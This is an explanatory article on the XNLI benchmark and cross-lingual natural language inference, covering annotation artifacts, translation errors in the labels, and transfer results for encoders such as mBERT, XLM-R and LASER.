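# XNLI and Cross-Lingual Natural Language Inference: Do Multilingual Models Transfer Reasoning Across Languages?

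## Natural language inference and the question of transfer

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and neutral otherwise. Researchers have used the task since the mid-2000s to test whether a system understands what it reads, and the best-known training sets are in English. *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) extended the task to fifteen languages, so that a model trained in English could be tested in Swahili or Thai. Models do better at this than many people expected. One explanation is that the model represents meaning in a way that its languages share, and another is that it has learned shallow patterns in English that happen to work in other languages too.

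### One judgement about two sentences

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) use the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example premise in their instructions for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors.
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the caption settles neither.
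- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." The dogs can't be running and sitting at once.

The sentences contradict each other only if the pets are the dogs, which the wording doesn't guarantee. Bowman and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which one sentence reports that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking, and neutral otherwise. Always assuming that two sentences describe the same event would make a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradict one about somebody's lunch, but without that assumption almost nothing except a sweeping universal claim could contradict anything. Bowman and colleagues addressed the problem by having both sentences describe the same photograph.

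"Follows from" is also looser here than in logic, where one sentence entails another when it is impossible for the first to be true and the second false. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, show that this standard excludes some pairs that people accept and admits others that they would reject. People accept that "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France", even though Paris could have ended up in another country. Readers who are told that most passengers survived a crash infer that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. A self-contradictory text, meanwhile, logically entails every sentence, including that El Paso is the capital of Texas. The most widely cited definition, from the computer scientist Ido Dagan and his collaborators, therefore relies on human judgment: a text entails a hypothesis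 if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. Korman and colleagues would also require that the reader be *justified* in drawing the inference from what the text expresses.

Either way, the standard is the judgment of an ordinary reader with ordinary background knowledge, but *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) points out that system builders have little guidance on how much knowledge that is. In practice, labels are decided by vote, an approach that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls "entailment by democracy".

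NLI tests a narrow kind of reasoning, in which the model makes one judgement about a premise and a hypothesis and chooses from three labels. The pairs still vary widely. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, list quantifiers, tense, belief, modality and ambiguity among the things a model has to handle. Some of their pairs require almost no inference, as when an air traffic controller "received" a transmission in the premise and "got" it in the hypothesis. Others require knowledge of the world. In one, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. The official label is neutral, though one of the four checkers chose entailment. A pair may require several facts at once, but the model never has to write down an intermediate result and build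 on it, and the label doesn't show how the model reached it, so tests of multi-step reasoning need other material. Some researchers have argued that a system that solved NLI perfectly would have to understand language as people do. They may well be right, but a high score on one corpus is much weaker evidence of understanding.

### What the crowdworkers left behind

The hand-labelled sets from the early entailment contests held fewer than a thousand examples each, and SICK, a larger set from 2014, had only 4,500 for training, still too few to train neural networks well. Bowman and colleagues collected 570,152 pairs for the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) by paying about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker read a photo's caption without seeing the photo, then wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. SNLI's weakness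 is that captions describe simple visible scenes. Williams and colleagues repeated the procedure with sentences from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission's report. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Four more people relabelled each development and test pair. All five labels agreed on only 58% of these pairs, though any single label matched the majority about 89% of the time. MultiNLI supplies the English training data for XNLI experiments, so the transferred models may have learned its writers' habits.

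Workers who had to write three sentences per prompt soon found shortcuts. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. For an SNLI premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the contradiction says that she is *not* taking money for them, and the neutral sentence adds a motive, that she wants to help provide for her family. For entailments, workers replaced a specific word with a general one or dropped a number. The example with the dogs contains many of these patterns ("animals", "outdoors", "to catch a stick") and probably primed the workers.

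Training a classifier on the hypothesis alone measures how much these habits reveal about the label. Inference requires a premise, so this hypothesis-only baseline should do no better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues tested it with a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. At about the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a neural sentence encoder in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*.

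| Accuracy without the premise (%) | Commonest label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Poliak and colleagues ran the check on ten datasets and beat the commonest label on six. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two whose hypotheses people had written to order. Not all of this is cheating. Some hypotheses are implausible whatever the premise, and knowing that is knowledge about the world. Much of it, though, rests on single words. Poliak and colleagues measure the giveaway as

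p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

With three equally common labels, a word unrelated to the label should appear with each one about a third of the time. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strongly associated with the contradiction label in SNLI or MultiNLI. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) documents similar artifacts in pairs whose hypotheses were written by a language model instead of crowdworkers.

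Full NLI models use the premise, but less than their scores suggest. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three models they tested scored 77.0% on MultiNLI overall, with 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones, which is still far above chance. Removing the easy items does not solve the problem, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a cue for the other two labels.

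The hypothesis-only check misses another kind of cue, which lies in the relation between the two sentences. If every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the premise probably entails the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 such pairs in the MultiNLI training set that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. A model following the rule would correctly label "The judge was paid by the actor" as entailing "The actor paid the judge", but would wrongly give the same label if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge".

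McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs of this sort, in half of which the hypothesis follows from the premise. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then the strongest English encoder. The models were nearly perfect when the correct label was entailment, but mostly scored below 10% when it was not, where chance is 50%. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI but 0% on HANS pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor." Crowdworkers scored only 76% on HANS, but they made errors about equally often on both labels, and linguists scored 97%.

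BERT's failures on HANS seem to have come mostly from the training data rather than the model. Other tests had shown that BERT keeps track of subjects and objects, and most of the failures went away when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, about 8% of its size. The improvement was uneven. When they left one type of passive sentence out of the added examples, BERT scored 0% on that type. Still, the result shows that an encoder can hold the grammatical information an inference needs even when fine-tuning produces a classifier that ignores it. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish what the encoder represents from what the classifier uses.

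### Carrying a classifier into another language

A multilingual encoder is a neural network that has been trained on text in many languages and turns sentences into vectors, which are lists of numbers. An early and much-studied example is multilingual BERT, or mBERT, which was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019, *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*). The training data did not mark which language a sentence was in or which sentences were translations of each other. All the languages share one vocabulary of subwords, which are common words and word fragments that can be combined to spell rarer words. Languages with the same script therefore have many subwords in common.

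Training comes in two stages. In pretraining, the network fills in words that the training program has hidden, which needs raw text and no labels. In fine-tuning, researchers continue the training on labelled examples of one task, here MultiNLI pairs, with a small classifier on top of the encoder. In zero-shot transfer, the fine-tuning data are in one language, usually English, the test is in another, and the model gets no examples of the task in the test language. (Zero-shot *prompting* is a different thing: giving a language model the task as an instruction without worked examples.)

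Machine translation offers two alternatives. Translate-train means translating the English training data into the target language and training a classifier on the result. Translate-test means translating the test items into English for a classifier trained on English. Conneau and colleagues note that translate-train requires maintaining a separate classifier for every language, while translate-test requires running a translation system at every use. Both methods depend on the quality of the translation.

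The usual summary of how much a model loses on the way is the transfer gap, which requires that the test items be translations of one another:

gap(L) = accuracy in English − accuracy in language L

*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) reports results for XLM-R, a later encoder pretrained on 100 languages. After fine-tuning on English, it scored 90.4% on the English development set of XNLI, 84.4% on the French and 72.8% on the Swahili, which gives gaps of 6.0 and 17.6 points. The gap measures only a difference in accuracy, so it can be small even when a model does not reason. A classifier that guesses at random in every language has a gap of zero, and one that relies on negation words has a small gap wherever it recognises those words.

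### Two explanations for transfer

The optimistic account, which can be called shared meaning, is that the encoder gives similar vectors to sentences that mean the same thing in different languages, and that a single inference procedure works on those vectors. Before anyone had tested mBERT on XNLI, Conneau and colleagues explained that if an English sentence's vector is close to its translation's, a classifier trained on English vectors can label both. This account combines two claims, one about the vectors and one about the procedure, and the first does not imply the second.

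The rival explanation is that models rely on surface regularities, which are of two different kinds. The first is cues within the premise-hypothesis pair, like those Gururangan and McCoy found in English, and these can survive translation. Conneau and colleagues report that in every XNLI language, a translation of "no", "not" or "never" is among the top two cues for contradiction. A classifier that relies on "not" will still work in German if the encoder treats "nicht" much as it treats "not". This requires some shared meaning, but only at the level of single words. Word overlap requires even less, since a model can detect that a hypothesis repeats the premise's subwords in a language it has barely learned.

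The other possible explanation is anchor points, the strings that two languages share, such as names, numbers, web addresses and words with the same spelling. They might help directly, when a subword from the fine-tuning data reappears in the test language. Pires and colleagues tested this across 16 languages on a simpler task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. An English-only BERT scored lower as subword overlap fell, dropping to nearly zero between languages with different scripts. mBERT scored between 40 and 70 out of 100 even with almost no overlap, so direct reuse cannot be the main explanation for its transfer on that task. But Pires and colleagues also suspected that anchor points help indirectly, because strings common to all languages may pull the words around them into one space during pretraining. In that case, anchor points would cause the shared meaning,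 and the two explanations would hardly compete.

All of these accounts allow for a good score on an ordinary test set, but they predict different results when researchers change the test items or the pretraining text.

| Change | Shared meaning | Cues inside the pair | Strings shared between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items where negation or overlap points to the wrong label | Accuracy holds | Accuracy collapses, in English too | No particular effect |
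| New wording that alters overlap and keeps the meaning | No change | Scores move | No particular effect |
| Premise in one language, hypothesis in another | Accuracy holds | Overlap stops helping; negation still helps | Better where spellings coincide |
| No shared strings in the pretraining text | Transfer survives | Transfer mostly survives | Transfer collapses |

Real models need not fit a single column. A model might use meaning in French, where it has a lot of training data, but rely on word overlap in Swahili. It might also have well-aligned vectors with a shallow classifier on top, which is roughly what we would expect to see if BERT's results on HANS were repeated in fifteen languages. Failure on a French version of HANS would then be little evidence against shared representations. Errors on the same items in French and English would even be some evidence for them, because the model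 would be transferring its English mistakes to French.

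## How XNLI was built and labelled

MultiNLI could supply training data for a cross-lingual test but not the test data, because its makers had kept the test portion private. Conneau and colleagues therefore collected new English sentence pairs by the same procedure and hired professionals to translate them all into fourteen languages.

### The English items

Conneau and colleagues took 250 sentences from each of the ten kinds of source used in MultiNLI, choosing only sentences that were not already in the published corpus. Nine of the sources belong to the Open American National Corpus. They include face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, travel guides, government documents and articles from the magazine *Slate*. The tenth is fiction. MultiNLI used several authors, but XNLI uses only *Captain Blood*, a 1922 novel by Rafael Sabatini.

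Workers from the pool that had written MultiNLI then wrote three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label, using the same prompts. With 250 premises from each of ten sources, this gave 7,500 pairs, 2,490 for development and 5,010 for testing. These sizes are consistent with each source contributing 83 premises to the development set and 167 to the test set, with all three hypotheses for a premise kept together.

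Four more workers labelled each pair, which made five labels with the writer's own. Conneau and colleagues report that at least three of the five labels agreed for 93% of the pairs. They kept the other 7% and marked them with a dash. That 7% is high compared with MultiNLI, where Williams and colleagues found no majority for only 1.8% of the pairs. The 93% may instead be the share of pairs where the majority agreed with the writer, which was 92.6% in MultiNLI.

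Artetxe and colleagues inspected the released files and found that the official, or gold, label is the writer's own, not the majority's choice as the paper says, so the four extra labels don't affect scores. The class balance is consistent with this. Entailment, neutral and contradiction each make up exactly a third of the development set, as they would if every premise contributed one of each, and a majority vote would almost certainly have made them unequal. In many items, both methods give the same label. For example, one Bulgarian record in the corpus of Conneau and colleagues has a boy telling his mother that he is home, and the hypothesis is that he called her as soon as the school bus dropped him off. The writer meant this as neutral, and three of the four checkers agreed, while the other chose contradiction.

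This matters more for high-scoring models. If XNLI's workers disagreed about as often as MultiNLI's, a careful reader who always gave the majority's answer would be marked wrong on roughly 7% of the items. XLM-R's 90.4% on the English development set is already close to that reader's score. A model could score higher than that reader by predicting the label the writer intended, and annotation artifacts would help it do so.

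### Fourteen translations

Translators hired through the One Hour Translation platform put the pairs into Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. Including English, XNLI has 7,500 pairs in each of fifteen languages, or 112,500 in total. Workers had labelled only the English pairs, and the translations reuse those labels, although Conneau and colleagues describe all 112,500 pairs as annotated.

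The translators handled premises and hypotheses separately so that nothing from the premise would carry over into the hypothesis. As a result, the two sentences in a pair don't always match. Htet and Dras (2025), in *Myanmar XNLI*, give a French example in which the premise ("You don't have to stay there") uses the polite *vous* and the hypothesis ("You can leave") uses the familiar *tu*, so a French reader could wonder whether both sentences address the same person. Separate translation also changes how many words the two sentences share, which later turned out to affect scores.

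Conneau and colleagues give three reasons for translating the examples instead of having workers in each country write their own hypotheses. First, speakers of different languages might understand the prompt a little differently, and translation keeps the fifteen test sets as alike as possible. Second, the researchers could rely on workers they already trusted instead of training a new pool for each language. Third, translation allows mixed pairs, such as an Urdu premise with a Bulgarian hypothesis. Because the premise and hypothesis can each be in any of fifteen languages, every item has 225 versions, for a total of more than 1.5 million combinations, though the researchers didn't test any of the mixed ones.

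The transfer gap depends on the first reason, because subtracting a Thai score from an English score makes sense only if the Thai items are equally hard. The drawback is that XNLI tests American content in every language. Conneau and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus doesn't capture cultural differences. They cite research on sentiment in Arabic and Spanish that attributed most of the problems with translated data to culture, and they describe XNLI as a step to take before that harder problem. The same English sentences caused difficulties when Htet and Dras had them translated into Myanmar (Burmese). Most Myanmar translators would take "Indians" to mean people from the neighbouring country, although an American text may well mean Native Americans.

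XNLI includes Swahili and Urdu because they have far less digital text than its other languages. Methods that learn from raw text or translations have less data in these two, so they show whether transfer reaches the languages that need it most. The figures below for pretraining text come from Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, those for Wikipedia from Htet and Dras, and those for translated sentences from Conneau and colleagues.

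| | French | Urdu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for pretraining XLM-R | about 50 GB | 5.7 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Wikipedia articles, July 2023 | 2,557,357 | 192,793 | 78,307 |
| Sentences paired with English, 2018 baselines | 500,000 to 2 million | 64,000 | 42,000 |

Swahili also uses the Latin alphabet and so shares many character strings with English, while Urdu uses a script derived from Persian. If shared strings mattered most for transfer, models should transfer better to Swahili than to Urdu, which Swahili's small amount of text wouldn't predict.

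### Whether the labels survived

Copying the English label is safe only if translation preserves the relation between the two sentences. Conneau and colleagues searched by hand and found a Chinese item where it didn't. The English premise has someone standing and the hypothesis describes the person as upright, which is an entailment. The Chinese translator rendered "upright" as "sitting upright", which makes the pair a contradiction. A translator who had seen the premise would probably have chosen another word. Conneau and colleagues thought such cases must be rare because this one had been hard to find.

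To check whether translation had changed the relation between the sentences, Conneau and colleagues had two bilingual annotators relabel 100 English items and 100 French ones. The items came from separate random parts of the development set so that nobody saw the same item in both languages. The annotators recovered the English label on 85% of the English items and 83% of the French ones, and Conneau and colleagues concluded that the relation had largely survived. That is plausible for French, but the evidence is thin. With about a hundred items in each language, chance could move the two-point difference by ten points in either direction. French also has many good translators, so its result is weak evidence about Urdu.

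Agrawal and colleagues later repeated the check by asking native speakers to relabel 200 random items each in English, Hindi and Urdu. Htet and Dras, who extended XNLI to Myanmar with volunteer translators, also had four bilingual annotators relabel 100 items each in English and Myanmar.

| Agreement with the copied label (%) | English items | Translated items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues, French | 85 | 83 | 2 |
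| Agrawal and colleagues, Hindi | 90.5 | 66.5 | 24 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, Urdu | 90.5 | 60 | 30.5 |
| Htet and Dras, Myanmar | 71.25 | 63.25 | 8 |

The English column varies by almost twenty points, so the results depend heavily on who does the labelling, and only differences within a study mean much. Even the large Hindi and Urdu differences could partly reflect the annotators. To address this, Agrawal and colleagues also had 200 machine translations of the English items relabelled. Agreement rose to 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu, so Google Translate preserved the labels better than XNLI's professional translators did, by 13.5 points in Hindi and 11 in Urdu.

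Some of the translation errors are easy to see. In one Urdu item, the English premise is "That was, that was a pretty scary day", but the translator rendered "pretty scary" as the Urdu for "beautiful". The hypothesis, that it was a relaxing day, contradicts the English premise but not the Urdu one. The label is still "contradiction", so a model that reads the Urdu correctly and answers "neutral" is marked wrong.

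*The Cross-Lingual NLI Corpus (XNLI)*, the corpus's web page by Conneau, Lample and colleagues, shows five sample items, and two of the labels look wrong. A French premise about an investment that paid for the renovation of more than a hundred flats is labelled as entailing that the flats were dumps and nobody repaired them. A Bulgarian premise that perfection is unattainable is labelled as entailing that you can be perfect if you try hard enough. The mistake may be only on the web page, since both hypotheses read like sentences that a worker wrote as contradictions.

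The native speakers agreed with the copied Urdu labels on 60% of their sample, while XLM-R, fine-tuned on English, matched the Urdu labels on 74.5% of the development set in experiments by Artetxe and colleagues. The samples differ, and the annotators may have been careless. The model may also have learned MultiNLI's labelling habits, which would help it match labels that someone reading only the Urdu would reject. Whatever the reason for the gap, agreement with XNLI's Urdu labels is a poor measure of how well a model understands Urdu.

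### The cues that came along

Translation also preserved the annotation artifacts. Conneau and colleagues ranked the words in the hypotheses by mutual information, which measures how much a word's presence reveals about the label. The top words were similar in all fifteen languages and overlapped with those Gururangan and colleagues had found in MultiNLI. In every language, translations of "no", "not" or "never" were among the top two cues for contradiction.

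Conneau and colleagues accepted such cues as unavoidable when people write the hypotheses. They expected a hypothesis-only baseline to do no better on XNLI than the roughly 53% that Gururangan and colleagues had measured on MultiNLI, but they did not report testing one in any language. Going back to a trusted pool of workers made the problem worse, because the people who had written the training data also wrote the test data, from the same prompts. Habits of theirs that a model learned in training therefore recur in the test, even in French or Thai. New writers in each country would have had their own habits, which might have matched the training data less well.

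### Encoders that copy an English encoder

The 2018 baselines are older than the multilingual encoders that made XNLI well known. Their main component is a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions and produces a vector at each word. The better version then keeps the largest value of each dimension across the sentence, a step called max pooling, as in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017). This produces one vector of fixed length per sentence.

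The classifier sees no words, only the premise's vector u and the hypothesis's vector v, combined as

[u, v, |u − v|, u * v]

In each dimension, the third part is the absolute difference between u and v, and the fourth is their product. If u were (0.9, 0.1) and v were (0.8, −0.5), the third part would be (0.1, 0.6) and the fourth (0.72, −0.05). The classifier can use these two parts to detect where the sentences differ and where they agree. Both stay the same if the premise and hypothesis are swapped, so the classifier also needs u and v themselves to learn that "dogs" entails "animals" but not the reverse. *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018) soon used the same four parts on XNLI.

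Conneau and colleagues encoded the premise and hypothesis separately and compared the two resulting vectors, although they knew that letting the sentences interact raises scores. Later encoders such as mBERT read both sentences together and can compare them word by word, which makes word overlap easy to detect. In this respect, the earlier design is a purer test of shared meaning.

To reach other languages, they first trained an English encoder and classifier on MultiNLI and froze both. Each of the other fourteen languages then got its own encoder, which learned from translated sentence pairs to give a sentence nearly the vector that the English encoder gives its translation. The training minimised an alignment loss:

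L_align(x, y) = dist(x, y) − λ (dist(x_c, y) + dist(x, y_c))

Here x is the vector of an English sentence, y is the vector of its translation, and dist is the straight-line distance between them. The vectors x_c and y_c belong to randomly chosen sentences that are *not* translations of the sentences they are paired with. The first term pulls translations together, and the other two push unrelated sentences apart. λ sets how strongly they are pushed.

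Conneau and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.25. Without any push, accuracy on the validation data was 1.1 points lower in French, 0.2 in Russian and 1.6 in Chinese. At λ = 0.5 it was four to five points lower in each language, perhaps because the two pushing terms together then weigh as much as the pull.

They also tried a ranking loss, which only requires a sentence to be closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence by some margin. It performed very badly. A French vector can meet that requirement and still be far from its English counterpart, and the classifier has learned its boundaries only for the regions where English vectors lie, so transfer in this design needs translations to be near each other. During training, accuracy in French, Arabic and Urdu rose as the alignment loss fell, which fits this explanation.

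The fourteen encoders were trained on publicly available translations. The French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese encoders used United Nations documents, the German, Greek and Bulgarian encoders used European Parliament proceedings, and the Turkish, Vietnamese and Thai encoders used film subtitles. The Swahili encoder used only news stories and translations of the Quran, but its test set included telephone calls and text from the novel *Captain Blood*.

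| Test accuracy (%) | English | French | Greek | Hindi | Urdu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate-train | 73.7 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 58.2 |
| Translate-test | 73.7 | 70.4 | 69.1 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| Aligned encoders | 73.7 | 67.7 | 68.9 | 64.1 | 58.4 | 55.7 |
| Averaged word vectors | 64.5 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 56.3 | 52.2 | 50.4 |

Translate-test scored highest in all fourteen languages. The aligned encoders were within 0.3 points of it in Greek, Vietnamese, Thai and Hindi, and they beat translate-train in seven languages. They did worst in Swahili, where they trailed translate-test by 6.1 points. Conneau and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to training data, because their translation systems had learned from far more text than the encoders had. The aligned encoder's 55.7% accuracy in Swahili is also only slightly better than the score on English MultiNLI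 of a classifier that reads only the hypothesis.

The last row comes from a much simpler encoder, which represents a sentence as the average of its word vectors and so ignores word order. It gives "The judge paid the actor" and "The actor paid the judge" the same representation. It still scored 60.3% in French, well above the 33% expected from random guessing, so a fair amount can transfer without any grammar. Ranking by transfer gap alone would favor this encoder over the aligned LSTM encoders, because its gap is smaller, at 4.2 points against 6.0 in French and 14.1 against 18.0 in Swahili.

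Results from the aligned encoders support the idea that one classifier can work in many languages when their vectors line up. But the researchers aligned the vectors themselves, using sentences they knew to be translations. This leaves open whether a model trained only on raw text in many languages would learn such an alignment on its own, a question that came up later with mBERT and XLM-R.

Conneau and colleagues judged XNLI a practical and challenging benchmark and found that translating the test data into English worked best. They considered aligned encoders an encouraging alternative that cost much less to run but needed more work to catch up. They suggested that it might be possible to encode the similarity between languages directly in the vectors, but did not argue that a model that did this would reason the same way in each language.

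## Transfer scores from English to other languages

The 2018 baseline encoders could transfer because their developers had aligned them with English using pairs of translated sentences. Within about a year, models trained mostly on raw text outperformed them, and average accuracy across XNLI's fifteen languages rose from 65.6% to 80.9%. Every model in the table learned the task only from English MultiNLI pairs.

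| Test accuracy (%) | English | French | Thai | Urdu | Swahili | Average of 15 | Swahili gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned encoders, 2018 | 73.7 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 65.6 | 18.0 |
| LASER | 73.9 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 11.7 |
| mBERT | 82.1 | 73.8 | 55.8 | 58.0 | 50.4 | 66.3 | 31.7 |
| XLM, raw text only | 83.2 | 76.5 | 69.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 71.5 | 18.6 |
| XLM, with translated sentences | 85.0 | 78.7 | 73.2 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 75.1 | 16.6 |
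| XLM-R | 89.1 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 80.9 | 15.2 |

The mBERT and XLM-R figures come from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which introduced XLM-R. The XLM figures come from *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (Lample and Conneau, 2019).

mBERT's improvement was mostly in English. It beat the 2018 encoders there by 8.4 points, but its fifteen-language average was only 0.7 points higher, and it did worse than they had in Greek, Turkish, Thai, Hindi, Urdu and Swahili. Its 50.4% in Swahili equals the score of the 2018 encoder that averaged word vectors and ignored word order. It is also below what a hypothesis-only classifier gets on English MultiNLI.

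The Swahili gap then halved:

mBERT: 82.1 − 50.4 = 31.7
XLM-R: 89.1 − 73.9 = 15.2

The transfer in these experiments is not quite zero-shot. Lample and Conneau used XNLI's development sets in the target languages to choose which version of a trained model to test. Conneau and colleagues used all fifteen development sets together to choose one XLM-R model for every language. When they chose a version of XLM the same way, its average accuracy dropped from 71.3% to 70.7%, so the labelled target-language data probably helped only a little.

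### More text, a bigger model and longer training

One difference between XLM and mBERT is that Lample and Conneau pretrained XLM on Wikipedia text in XNLI's fifteen languages, while mBERT covered 104. A version of XLM covering 100 languages had nearly the same average accuracy (71.3% against 71.5%) but scored 58.0% in Swahili, 6.6 points below the fifteen-language version. Conneau and colleagues call the loss of accuracy from adding languages the curse of multilinguality. When they increased the number of languages in a model of fixed size from 7 to 100, average accuracy fell from 71.8% to 67.7%, although going from 7 to 15 had helped, especially in languages with little training text.

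Lample and Conneau also tried pretraining on English sentences paired with their translations. Words were hidden in both sentences, so the model could use the translation to help predict a missing English word. This raised the average score by 3.6 points. Swahili gained 3.8 points and Urdu 3.9, although much of their translated text came from the Quran. English gained 1.8, so the gaps between English and these two languages narrowed by only about two points.

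XLM-R was trained without the translated sentences used for XLM. Its training text was more than two terabytes of web pages in 100 languages from CommonCrawl, a public archive of the web. For languages with little text, this was on average about a hundred times as much as Wikipedia provided. The model has 24 layers and 550 million parameters, and Conneau and colleagues trained it for much longer than XLM. They found that the XLM experiments had stopped too early, because the models kept improving on XNLI after their word predictions had levelled off. Longer training and other changes to the procedure raised the score of XLM without translations from 71.3% to more than 75%, about what XLM had reached with translations.

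XLM-R differs from XLM in several ways, but Conneau and colleagues isolated the effect of the training text by pretraining two models of the same design on seven languages, one on Wikipedia and one on CommonCrawl.

| Test accuracy (%) | English | French | Chinese | Urdu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 82.3 | 76.8 | 73.1 | 62.3 | 60.8 |
| CommonCrawl | 85.7 | 78.6 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 71.2 |

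Pretraining on web text instead of Wikipedia raised accuracy by 10.4 points in Swahili and 1.8 in French. Conneau and colleagues also pretrained a model on Swahili alone. Because its pretraining included no English, it must have learned the task from a machine-translated Swahili copy of MultiNLI. It scored 60.1% with Wikipedia text and 70.8% with web text, almost exactly what the seven-language models scored without any Swahili examples of the task. For models of this size, learning the task in English therefore did not noticeably lower accuracy in Swahili. The Wikipedia models scored lower because they were pretrained on too little Swahili text.

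XLM-R also reversed the 2018 finding that translating the test items into English works best. It beat RoBERTa, a strong English-only encoder tested on the translated items, in all fourteen languages other than English, averaging 80.3% to RoBERTa's 76.8%. The comparison favors transfer because it used translations released by XNLI's makers in 2018, and better translation systems were available by the time XLM-R was tested.

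### Lower in English, flatter elsewhere

The scores of LASER, the encoder in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, vary much less across languages. LASER reads a sentence in any of 93 languages and compresses it into a single vector of 1,024 numbers. During training, a second network had to translate the sentence into English or Spanish from that vector alone, so the vector had to contain whatever information the translation needed. The researchers trained the two networks on 223 million translated sentence pairs, then discarded the second network, froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on its vectors for English premises and hypotheses.

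The LASER classifier came within five points of its English score in eleven of the fourteen other languages, and it did slightly better in Bulgarian (74.2%) than in English (73.9%). Its scores in Arabic and Chinese were each only 2.5 points below English. But its English score is 15 points below XLM-R's. LASER, like the 2018 baselines, encodes the two sentences separately, while XLM-R can match them word by word.

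One experiment suggests that improving English inference can itself harm transfer. The researchers added English NLI as a second training task for the encoder and gave it increasing weight. At the highest weight, English accuracy rose from 73.7% to 75.2%, while the average over the other languages fell from 69.9% to 61.9%. The extra training probably moved the vectors of English sentences away from those of their translations. *Learning Cross-Lingual Sentence Representations via a Multi-task Dual-Encoder Model* (Chidambaram, Yang and colleagues, 2018) also included English NLI among its encoder's training tasks. That encoder scored about 65% in French, Spanish and German and 63% in Chinese, well below LASER, though the two differ in many other ways.

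LASER's small gaps are partly a matter of arithmetic, because a model that is weak in English has less to lose. Since guessing scores about 33.3% in any language, one correction is to ask how much of the model's advantage over guessing survives:

kept(L) = (accuracy in L − 33.3) / (accuracy in English − 33.3)

In Swahili, mBERT keeps 35% of its English advantage over chance, LASER 71% and XLM-R 73%. By this measure, LASER transfers to Swahili no better than XLM-R, although its accuracy gap between English and Swahili is 3.5 points smaller. XLM-R's gap is half of mBERT's, but its improvement over mBERT is larger than that suggests.

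### Which languages lag

Swahili and Urdu have the largest gaps under XLM-R, followed by Hindi (12.2 points) and Thai (11.0). The usual explanations for a large gap are that the language has little training text or is unlike English. The table compares the amount of training text with the gap for nine languages. The text sizes for French, Urdu and Swahili come from Agrawal and colleagues, and the rest from Conneau and colleagues.

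| | Pretraining text for XLM-R (GB) | XLM-R gap | Translated sentences for LASER | LASER gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53 | 4.0 | 4.8 million | 1.0 |
| French | about 50 | 5.0 | 8.8 million | 2.0 |
| Bulgarian | 58 | 5.1 | 4.9 million | −0.3 |
| German | 67 | 5.2 | 8.7 million | 1.3 |
| Greek | 47 | 6.2 | 6.5 million | 1.1 |
| Russian | 278 | 7.9 | 9.3 million | 1.8 |
| Arabic | 28 | 9.3 | 8.2 million | 2.5 |
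| Swahili | 1.6 | 15.2 | 173,000 | 11.7 |
| Urdu | 5.7 | 15.3 | 746,000 | 12.9 |

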